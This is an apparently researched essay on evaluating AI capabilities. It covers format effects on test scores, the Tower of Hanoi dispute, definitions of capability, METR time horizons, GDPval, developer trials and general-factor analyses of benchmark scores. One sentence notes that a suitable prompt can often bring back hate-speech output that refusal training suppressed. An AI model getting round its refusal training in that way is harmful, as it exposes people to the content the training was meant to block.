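Models may score higher when given a choice of answers partly because of lucky guesses. The grammar test avoids this problem because both formats offered two options. One pair of sentences was "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the easier format, the researchers checked which sentence the model found more probable. In the harder one, they asked it which was more grammatical and told it to reply 1 or 2. Two families of models, Pythia and OLMo, did hardly better than chance when asked. A tester who used only that format might have concluded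 that they had no knowledge of grammar, although comparing the probabilities directly generally gave better results.

The harder format generally lowered smaller models' scores more. This trend was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and predicting the last word of a passage, but not for questions like the one about the coat. Among the Pythia models, the gap between formats hardly changed with size. Hu and Frank suggest that larger models handle extra work better, such as interpreting a question or keeping track of an intermediate result. They also tested one model on analogies and word prediction at ten stages of its training, and its abilities showed up earlier in the easier formats.

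These results probably matter less for GPT-4. Unlike GPT-4, the 13 models had not been tuned to follow instructions, so a plain question was a bigger obstacle for them. Which format demands less also varies. In another study that Hu and Frank mention, models did better at writing answers than at choosing them, perhaps because the wrong options were deliberately tempting.

### Judging failures by human standards

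Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that when researchers distinguish competence from performance, they readily say that a model's success doesn't prove competence, but rarely that a competent model can still fail. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always means the ability is missing.

Their best example is a study that found people were better than language models at making a verb agree with a distant subject in sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When another researcher later put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

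A model can also fail because it can't do enough computation before it answers. Writing out intermediate steps lets it solve problems that it can't solve in a single pass, and reasoning models often improve when they can write more steps. Another possible cause is interference inside the network. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2, can learn a general method but still make mistakes because answers they memorised earlier interfere with it. Further training removes the memorised answers, and the mistakes disappear.

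Millière and Rathkopf also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model isn't really competent if it succeeds in a different way from people. A network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person would do it that way. A table of memorised sums would not count as competence, because it would be useless for any sum it didn't contain.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence. Even a fair test can be failed by a model that has the ability, if competence is, as Millière and Rathkopf define it, the capacity to meet a standard "under ideal conditions". But they don't say exactly how much help those conditions may include. A student who can do a sum only with pencil and paper has a real ability, but it isn't mental arithmetic.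 When a model succeeds only with a long chain of written steps, we can likewise say that it has the ability only when it can use those steps.

### What it means to have a capability

People constantly test models for capabilities, but Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, point out that hardly anyone has asked what a capability is. They propose that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds when it tries, under some set of conditions that includes the prompt, the tokenizer and the method of choosing each next word.

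Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying to add if adding is the best explanation of its answer, so a model can try without necessarily wanting anything. Suppose it answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when "+" becomes "plus". If the prompt had told it to answer "57" to every question, changing the numbers would make no difference, and the correct answer would be a coincidence. The model wouldn't count as trying to add in that case, or if it had memorised the answer.

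We can test this analysis on three kinds of doubtful success.

A model that succeeds only with a special prompt still has the capability, provided that the prompt doesn't give away the answer. By this standard, GPT-4 could add two-digit numbers in base 9, since it did so fairly reliably when given 16 examples. An ordinary user might still get a wrong answer, and Harding and Sharadin accept that what a model can do in everyday use is a separate question. They also think that comparing two models fairly may require a different prompt for each, since the same prompt can suit one model and hinder the other.

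On their account, a model that succeeds only after further training is a new model. If very little training was enough, this is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. So when Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 to multiply, the result showed what the retrained model could do and very little about the original. By contrast, training a model to refuse requests for hate speech mostly changes how often it tries to produce it, and the right prompt can often bring the behaviour back.

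One success in fifty tries doesn't normally count as evidence of an ability, because it isn't reliable. A program that picked every word at random would also produce a correct answer occasionally. With so few tries, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 11%.

The last verdict has exceptions. If the task is dangerous, even one success may be too many. A low success rate can also be useful if a program can recognise a correct answer. With a 2% chance on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 200 tries is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The model and the checking program can then do the task together, though the model can't do it reliably alone.

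The analysis doesn't specify what success rate counts as "reliably", and it can be hard to tell a failed attempt from no attempt. If 49 of the 50 answers were refusals, the model succeeded on its only attempt. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming a capability on such limited evidence.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Researchers at Apple started a much larger argument about what failures show with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, people crossing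 a river, and stacking blocks.

The team ran 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a program. On small puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero. As they approached this size, the reasoning models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. The researchers concluded that these models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

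Critics replied that the models had to write out every move and could run out of space under the 64,000-token limit. If a move takes ten tokens to write, a solution needs about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, so a full answer is impossible from about 13 disks. But according to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the models' performance fell sharply beyond about eight disks. At that size, the moves themselves would take only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't explain why the decline began there.

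A small, constant error rate explains more of the collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.99, and one illegal move spoils the answer, it will solve 73% of puzzles with 5 disks, 8% with 8 and almost none with 10. The model is equally good at every move, so its score can collapse without a sudden loss of ability. But this doesn't explain why the models also reasoned less on the larger puzzles.

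*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such an answer going wrong. Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without extended reasoning, had to move seven disks, which takes at least 127 moves. It broke a rule at move 23 and made more illegal moves after that, and at move 63 its output stated that all the disks had arrived. The model evidently wasn't tracking the disks' positions.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a different test, which asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short computer program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Their accuracy was very high, and they used fewer than 5,000 tokens. The comment took this as evidence that their reasoning was intact, but called the testing preliminary. The program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models may have recalled it from their training text. Apple's team had found that giving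 the models an explicit algorithm didn't help them. Together, the two results suggest that the models knew a method for solving the puzzle but couldn't carry it out for hundreds of moves without a mistake.

The objection to the river puzzle was more damaging, because some versions of it had no solution. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. Apple used a three-person boat for more than three pairs, which makes the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs, so failing those versions is no evidence of a missing ability. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* repeated two of the experiments and found that models could solve large river puzzles once the unsolvable ones were removed, but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks.

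Apple's result therefore supports only the narrower claim that reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at writing out every step of some long procedures, even when each step was simple. This matters to anyone who relies on a model for long tasks without tools or checks. The result doesn't show that the models' reasoning was an illusion, since a person who knew the method could easily make a mistake while writing out 1,023 moves. These models are also well behind the leading systems of October 2026.

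### When can a claim of competence be refuted?

If testers can blame every failure on the prompt, the tokenizer or the length of the answer, no result will ever count against the claim that a model has an ability. Harding and Sharadin's definition makes such excuses easy, because it requires success under only *some* set of conditions. Nobody can try every prompt, so a defender of the claim can always say that the right one hasn't been found.

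Firestone concluded that nine image-recognition networks probably lacked the ability to tell whether two shapes were the same. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but were at or near chance when they had to tell whether the shapes were the same. On one version of that problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. The networks and the people chose between the same two answers, so a restricted list of labels couldn't have caused the failure. The pictures were simple and didn't obviously favour people, and even ducklings and insects can manage similar tasks. Firestone's conclusion covers only networks of that kind, and is little evidence about later systems with a different design.

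An excuse for a model's failure deserves to be taken seriously if its proponents name a specific obstacle and predict how the model will perform without it. In the dispute over analogies, Webb and colleagues attributed GPT-4's failures to trouble with counting. When they let it count with code, its accuracy rose to about the human level. If the score had stayed low, their defence would have been much weaker. An optimist who then kept blaming new obstacles after each failure would be protecting the claim that GPT-4 has the ability from the evidence against it.

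Much of this confusion would disappear if researchers replaced "the model can do it" with a claim that contains five details:

- the task, including its size or difficulty;
- the conditions, such as the version of the model, the time or token limit, and the available tools;
- the elicitation, including the prompt and any worked examples;
- the success rate;
- the number of attempts, both in total and on each problem.

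Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 problems with three to five blocks when it was given the rules in English and one worked example, but no outside checker. This result is much more useful than the claim "GPT-4 can't plan", which is too vague to check. Others can repeat the test and see how the result changes with a better prompt or a checker.

The number of attempts matters especially when the score is zero. A model that fails all of 25 independent attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 11%, while 300 failures would lower that limit to about 1%. Testers should also choose the best prompt on one set of problems and report the score on another, as OpenAI did with most of its exams. When a model fails, testers should list every prompt and tool they tried, because failure after a thorough search is much stronger evidence of a missing ability than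 failure on one short question.

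## Do test scores predict performance on real work?

A law firm can assume that a new graduate who has passed the bar exam will also remember yesterday's meeting and ask a client for a missing date. GPT-4 passed the exam too, but the firm could not assume the same of it, so researchers have to check separately how well a model's test scores predict its performance on real work.

### How exam questions differ from jobs

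An exam question is short, contains every fact the candidate needs, and comes with a marking scheme. A lawyer's client tells a long story, leaves out facts that matter, and may be asking the wrong question. The lawyer has to work out what the problem is before she can solve it, and she may not learn for months whether her advice was any good. The tasks in a job also depend on one another, so an early mistake can spoil later work.

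Bean and colleagues' review showed that most AI benchmarks are closer to the exam. Automatic scoring takes little effort and also makes training easier. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. Benchmarks therefore tend to sample the work that developers find easiest to train for, and a high score is likely to overstate performance on other work.

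### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026; working paper 2023) reports a 2023 field experiment that tested GPT-4 on tasks much closer to a job. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do a similar task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts. The consultants had a reason to try, because good results could help their bonuses and promotions.

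About half of them, 385 people, developed a new shoe for a neglected market. The project had 18 parts, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had tried the project on GPT-4 beforehand to confirm that simple prompts produced good answers.

The other 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that led to a different answer. GPT-4 tended to answer wrongly when someone simply pasted in the whole case.

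| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: average quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe project: parts completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe project: time to reach the last part | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

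On the shoe project, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more parts, worked 25.1% faster and produced answers that graders rated about 32% higher on average. Consultants who had done worse on the baseline task gained most. But when people with experience in footwear design graded the shoe ideas for creativity alone, the two GPT-4 groups scored only 12% and 14% higher than the group without it.

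On the brand case, GPT-4 lowered accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points. The consultants who used it were faster, and graders who had not seen the right answer found their recommendations more coherent, even when the recommendations were wrong. Consultants who also received the introduction to prompting were right less often than those who had GPT-4 alone, although the difference could be due to chance.

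The experiment doesn't show how common such tasks were in consulting. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* (One Useful Thing) that the brand case was "carefully selected to ensure that the AI couldn't come to a correct answer". The team had struggled to design a task that consultants would reliably do better than GPT-4. Since the researchers pretested both tasks on GPT-4, neither the 32% gain nor the 19-point loss estimates the effect on consulting as a whole. Both figures also describe people working with GPT-4, so the loss partly reflects the consultants' misplaced trust. The experiment does show that people who knew this kind of work well could not easily tell where GPT-4 would fail.

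### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The January 2026 set had 228.
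2. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. The model tries each task six times, with tools.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones.
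5. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, with an uncertainty interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. In May 2026, when METR published a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that it did not consider horizons above 16 hours measurable with the same tasks. METR released an update with much longer tasks in November, but the full title of the report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

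The curve also gives a model's chances on tasks of other lengths. As an example, assume that each doubling of task length lowers the logarithm of the odds of success by 0.6. If *h* is the model's horizon and *t* the length of the task, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6 × log₂(h/t))).

Each doubling of a task's length then multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55. On a 3.5-minute task, GPT-4's odds are 1 to 1. A one-hour task is 17 times as long, or 4.1 doublings, so the odds fall to about 0.085 to 1, a success rate of 8%. An 80% success rate requires odds of 4 to 1, which means halving the task's length 2.3 times, from 3.5 minutes to about 0.7 minutes.

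The next table applies the same assumed slope to three later models. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the other two come from METR's January table.

| Model | 50% horizon (measured) | Success on a one-hour task (calculated) | 80% horizon (calculated) | 99% horizon (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 8% | 42 seconds | 1 second |
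| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 50% | 12 minutes | 18 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 75% | 43 minutes | 1 minute |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 90% | 2.4 hours | 3.6 minutes |

If the assumed slope is roughly right, Claude Opus 4.6 could do three- to four-minute tasks 99% of the time, and GPT-4 could do them half the time. The 99% column is the least certain because it depends most on that slope.

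Unlike an exam percentile, a time horizon doesn't rank the model against other candidates. GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam changed with the comparison group, although its score stayed the same. A time horizon has no maximum, so the same scale can be used for both GPT-4 and a model whose horizon is 200 times longer. It also shows how success falls as tasks get longer, which an exam of short questions can't do.

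### Objections to time horizons

A model's measured time horizon depends on the choice of tasks. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within software, the estimates changed when METR revised its tasks in January 2026. The horizon of the March 2023 GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and a later version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Most of the new estimates were within the old uncertainty intervals, which were wide.

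The human times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Its estimates of task length exclude people who gave up, answered wrongly or ran out of time (emptysqua.re, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

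The shortage of hard tasks makes this worse for the newest models. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

A different problem for GPT-4 is that METR's curve assumes a task gets steadily harder for a model each time its length doubles. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and finds that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon is in the 2-to-30-minute range, so a small change in the model or the tasks can move it by many minutes.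 For the same reason, the constant slope in the example above probably understates GPT-4's chances on a 20-minute task.

The most common-sense objection is that a 50% success rate is too low for real work, such as preparing tax returns. METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. It adds that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. These are good reasons to track progress with the 50% horizon, but they don't justify saying that a model with a two-hour horizon "can do" two-hour tasks.

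Models that average 50% can also be very different from each other. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks GPT-5 always solved could rely on it for those, but the consultants' difficulty with the brand case suggests that users often don't know.

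### Tests closer to paid work

OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025 to test models on tasks that experienced professionals had taken from their own jobs. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, they judged the best model's work at least as good as the expert's on nearly half of the tasks. GPT-4o did far worse. The Remote Labor Index, released the same autumn by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gave AI agents whole freelance projects in fields such as design, animation and architecture. The best agent produced work that a client would accept on only a few per cent of the projects.

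These results differ so much mainly because the tests involve different kinds of work. A GDPval task comes with a clear brief and the necessary files, and the output is usually a document. A freelance project can take days, involves drawings, video or 3D models, and fails if one essential file is missing or broken. A model could therefore write an expert's report quite well and still be unable to deliver a finished animation.

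Scores on newer tests of this type have continued to rise. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, which has longer assignments. OpenAI also says that Astra passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a legal benchmark where an invented citation means a score of zero. OpenAI is reporting on its own product, and a lead over another model doesn't show that the work is good enough to use.

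Epoch AI, a research institute, tested this more directly by giving six models tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The six included the two top models on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In its November update, METR reported a similar result on work that requires judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

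OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on its researchers' everyday tasks rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, as agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

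These figures give a rough check on the slope of 0.6 in the worked example. Doubling the length of the task lowered the logarithm of the odds of success by about 0.7 in March and 0.5 in October. But the success rates were much lower than we would expect from METR's tests. By the formula above, the older Claude Opus 4.6 should complete about 77% of three-hour tasks on METR's test.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, whereas estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap arises because task length is measured differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold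 adjustment would leave the benchmark estimates three or four times longer. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain because Naam extrapolated his benchmark figures from the capabilities index. But his conclusion that real work is harder for models agrees with METR's finding that models do worse on messier tasks.

### Developers working with AI

In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they already knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. The programmers took 19% longer on those tasks, although they had expected the tools to save time and still believed afterwards that the tools had.

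One of the main models the developers used was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon on METR's test was about an hour. That horizon is measured against people who are new to the code, while these developers knew their code thoroughly. They also had to explain the task to the model, wait, read what it wrote and bring it up to the project's standards. A program that checks only whether the code works doesn't measure most of that effort.

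METR measured the slowdown in early 2025. Later that year it started a second experiment with newer tools, and its February 2026 update suggested a speed-up. METR considered the new estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept some tasks out of the experiment. If those were the tasks AI helps with most, the true speed-up was larger than the measured one.

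### Reliability and the cost of checking

The time needed to check a model's work explains much of the difference between these results. Suppose a person can do a task by hand in *T* minutes, and a model does it correctly with probability *p*. If the person spends *c* minutes checking the model's answer and redoes the task whenever it is wrong, the average time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* minutes. Using the model therefore saves time only if *c* is less than *pT*. For a one-hour task, checking must take less than 30 minutes if the model is right half the time, or less than 54 minutes if it is right 90% of the time.

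A consultant can read a press release in a minute and tell whether it is good enough. To check GPT-4's answer on the brand case, she had to go through the interviews and the spreadsheet herself, which was most of the work. Many consultants apparently didn't do this, so they saved time but were less accurate. The developers checked the model's work at least enough to meet their projects' standards, and this took them more time than the model had saved.

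An average score doesn't show how often a user will have to step in. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's figure that, on a benchmark of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly five times out of five. If its chance of success was the same on every question, it averaged about 91% on a single attempt, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.625. If it always succeeded on some questions and always failed on the rest, it averaged 62.5%. In the second case, an analyst who can see which questions it fails could work around them. In the first, she would have to check every answer, because any of them might be among the 9% that are wrong.

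## Do scores on many tasks reveal one general ability?

If a single ability explained all of a model's scores, a few tests would be enough to predict how well it would do on untested tasks. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether one ability explains people's scores. Researchers have applied the psychologists' methods to language models and found that the models' scores on different tests correlate even more strongly than people's.

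### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that one underlying ability, which he called *g*, was responsible. Later researchers found the same pattern across many cultures and sets of tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024; first version 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means one score doesn't help predict the other and 1 means it predicts the other perfectly.

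A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Researchers often look for one using principal component analysis. They first put the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average score and dividing by its spread. They then find the weighted sum of these scaled scores that varies most from person to person. This sum is the first principal component, and its share of the total variance shows how much of the variation a single number can capture.

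If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.8, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.8) / 5, or 84%, of the variance in standardized scores. The baseline for five tests is 20%, the share it would account for if the tests were completely unrelated. For ten tests that correlate at 0.5, about the average for people, the share is 55%. Published figures for people are mostly between 40% and 60%.

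The general factor predicts how well people do at school and at work, and versions of it from quite different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. But a general factor can appear without any general ability, as Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. A general factor could also appear because abilities help each other develop. For example, reading improves a child's vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reasoning problems easier to follow.

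In *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute distinguishes psychometric *g*, the first component of a set of scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain why the scores correlate. Psychometric *g* may be only a summary, just as a cost-of-living index summarises prices without causing any of them. Psychometric *g* also describes differences among those who take the tests, not how able they are as a group. Researchers have found general factors in dogs, orangutans and deer, but finding one in deer does not show that deer are highly intelligent.

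### The same pattern in language models

Ilić and Gignac treated language models as the test-takers. In March 2024 they collected the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were slight variants of others, so they removed near-duplicates and kept 591. The 12 tests included GSM8K and several that they assembled from MMLU questions. Every correlation between tests was positive, averaging 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores. The test that correlated most strongly with the general factor was a set of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions.

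The tests themselves explain part of the difference from people. Half of them had more than 500 questions each, which reduces the effect of luck, and a model doesn't get tired halfway through. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also narrower than a full IQ test, with nothing on spatial ability, memory or speed, and the three that covered specialist knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically one test. People's scores on the verbal parts of the Wechsler IQ test correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, not far below the models' 0.63 on the short tests.

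Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities under the general factor: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Psychologists find such abilities in people, and some definitions of AGI have since borrowed them. The statistical model with four abilities failed, and after some adjustment to the data they settled on a general factor plus one ability that combined knowledge and reading. That structure needs to be confirmed on other language models. The general factor is better supported because it depends mostly on the positive correlations.

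They called it "artificial general ability" and left open whether it represents intelligence or only achievement, the knowledge and skill a model acquired in training. Gignac had argued elsewhere that the evidence may favour achievement, since a test of intelligence needs problems that are new to the test-taker. Nobody can be sure that the problems in published benchmarks are new to a model. He had also proposed defining AGI as the presence of a general factor, at any level of ability. By that definition, the 591 models already had AGI, although they answered fewer than half of the questions correctly on average. Bubeck and colleagues' claim was instead about how well one model performed.

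Other researchers have repeated the analysis with different samples. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) needed three factors to account for the scores: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor and treats it as a defect of current benchmarks, because so many of them measure the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, has by far the largest sample.

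| Source | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | general factor: 66% of the variance |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | 4,395 | 19 | largest of five factors: 72% of the variance that the tests share |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | single factor: 75% of the variance |
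| *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* | 19 | 5 | first component: 90% of the variance |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the methods differ and the baseline is higher for a small set of tests. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models, released from February 2019 to December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half the possible scores were missing. His 90% comes from the 19 models with scores on all five of MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, MATH (contest problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). He also rated these models on a scale from 0 (the weakest) to 100 (the strongest), where GPT-4 got 58, GPT-4o 86 and o1-preview 100.

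### Why unrelated skills can correlate

Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age, but most of the correlation disappears among children of the same age. Scores on different tasks can correlate across language models for a similar reason, since models released later are better at nearly everything.

Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of a trend that depends only on its release date and a part that is independent of the trend and of every other test. If the trend has a variance of 4 and the independent part a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 5. Two tests share only the trend, so their covariance is 4 and their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. With five such tests, the first principal component would explain 84% of the variance, even though the scores are related only through release date.

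Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings. It warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Rankings can differ more when a benchmark covers only models from the past year.

Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to the scores on each of his five benchmarks against release date, then analysing how far each model was above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance on each benchmark. Yet the leftover scores had an average correlation of 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell only from 90% to 77%. A straight line can't fully remove a trend that speeds up, so some of the 77% may still come from release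 date, but probably not most of it.

Models released at the same time also differ in size, and a developer's larger model is usually better than its smaller one at law, biology and programming alike. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its general ability. Ability rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more gradually after that.

Kearns argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor largely reflects model size. He analysed scores on 19 sets of questions, on tasks ranging from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects, from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the hardest BIG-bench tasks. The average correlation between scores on different sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the effect of size. In his preferred analysis, the dominant factor split into three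 factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

His evidence for this explanation is mixed. Size accounted for a little under half of the variation in the dominant factor. His preferred analysis also both added model size and replaced straight-line relationships between ability and score with S-shaped ones. When he used the S-shaped curves without adding size, he got almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the switch to S-shaped curves seems to explain most of the change in the factors. Whether one factor dominates can therefore depend on how researchers transform the scores.

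If making a network larger really does improve many skills at once, then those skills have a common cause, and the correlation between them is not an illusion in the way the shoe-size correlation is. This cause differs in kind from the one Spearman had in mind, because it lies in how the developer built the model and need not correspond to any single mechanism the model uses to solve problems.

Two other common causes have no close equivalent in people. Nearly all language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so a model that has seen more good text about law has probably seen more about biology too. Laboratories also know which benchmarks people will use to judge their next model, and they work to raise scores on all of them. Both causes would produce positive correlations between scores even if the skills were unrelated inside the model.

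### Did the general factor weaken?

Krakauer argues that the general factor grew stronger and then weaker as laboratories changed their methods. On four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval), the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for April to September 2024, and 64% after the first reasoning models appeared. He suggests that in the earlier period every laboratory was training larger networks on more text, which improved all the skills together, and that developers later began to specialise.

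The 64% could easily be due to chance, because it comes from only four models. In one check, Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models at random, which destroys any real connection between the tests. The first component of the shuffled scores still reached 64% about one time in twenty, and this would happen more often with four models. He acknowledges that the four-model result can't be tested and calls it descriptive.

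The earlier decline is better supported. On the five-benchmark set, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the first two periods, with seven models in each. Krakauer takes this as a sign that the models had become more different. But some of the tests were also becoming too easy. When all the leading models score near the maximum on GSM8K, the small differences between them are mostly luck, which is unrelated to how they score on other tests. That would lower the correlations even if the models were as alike as before.

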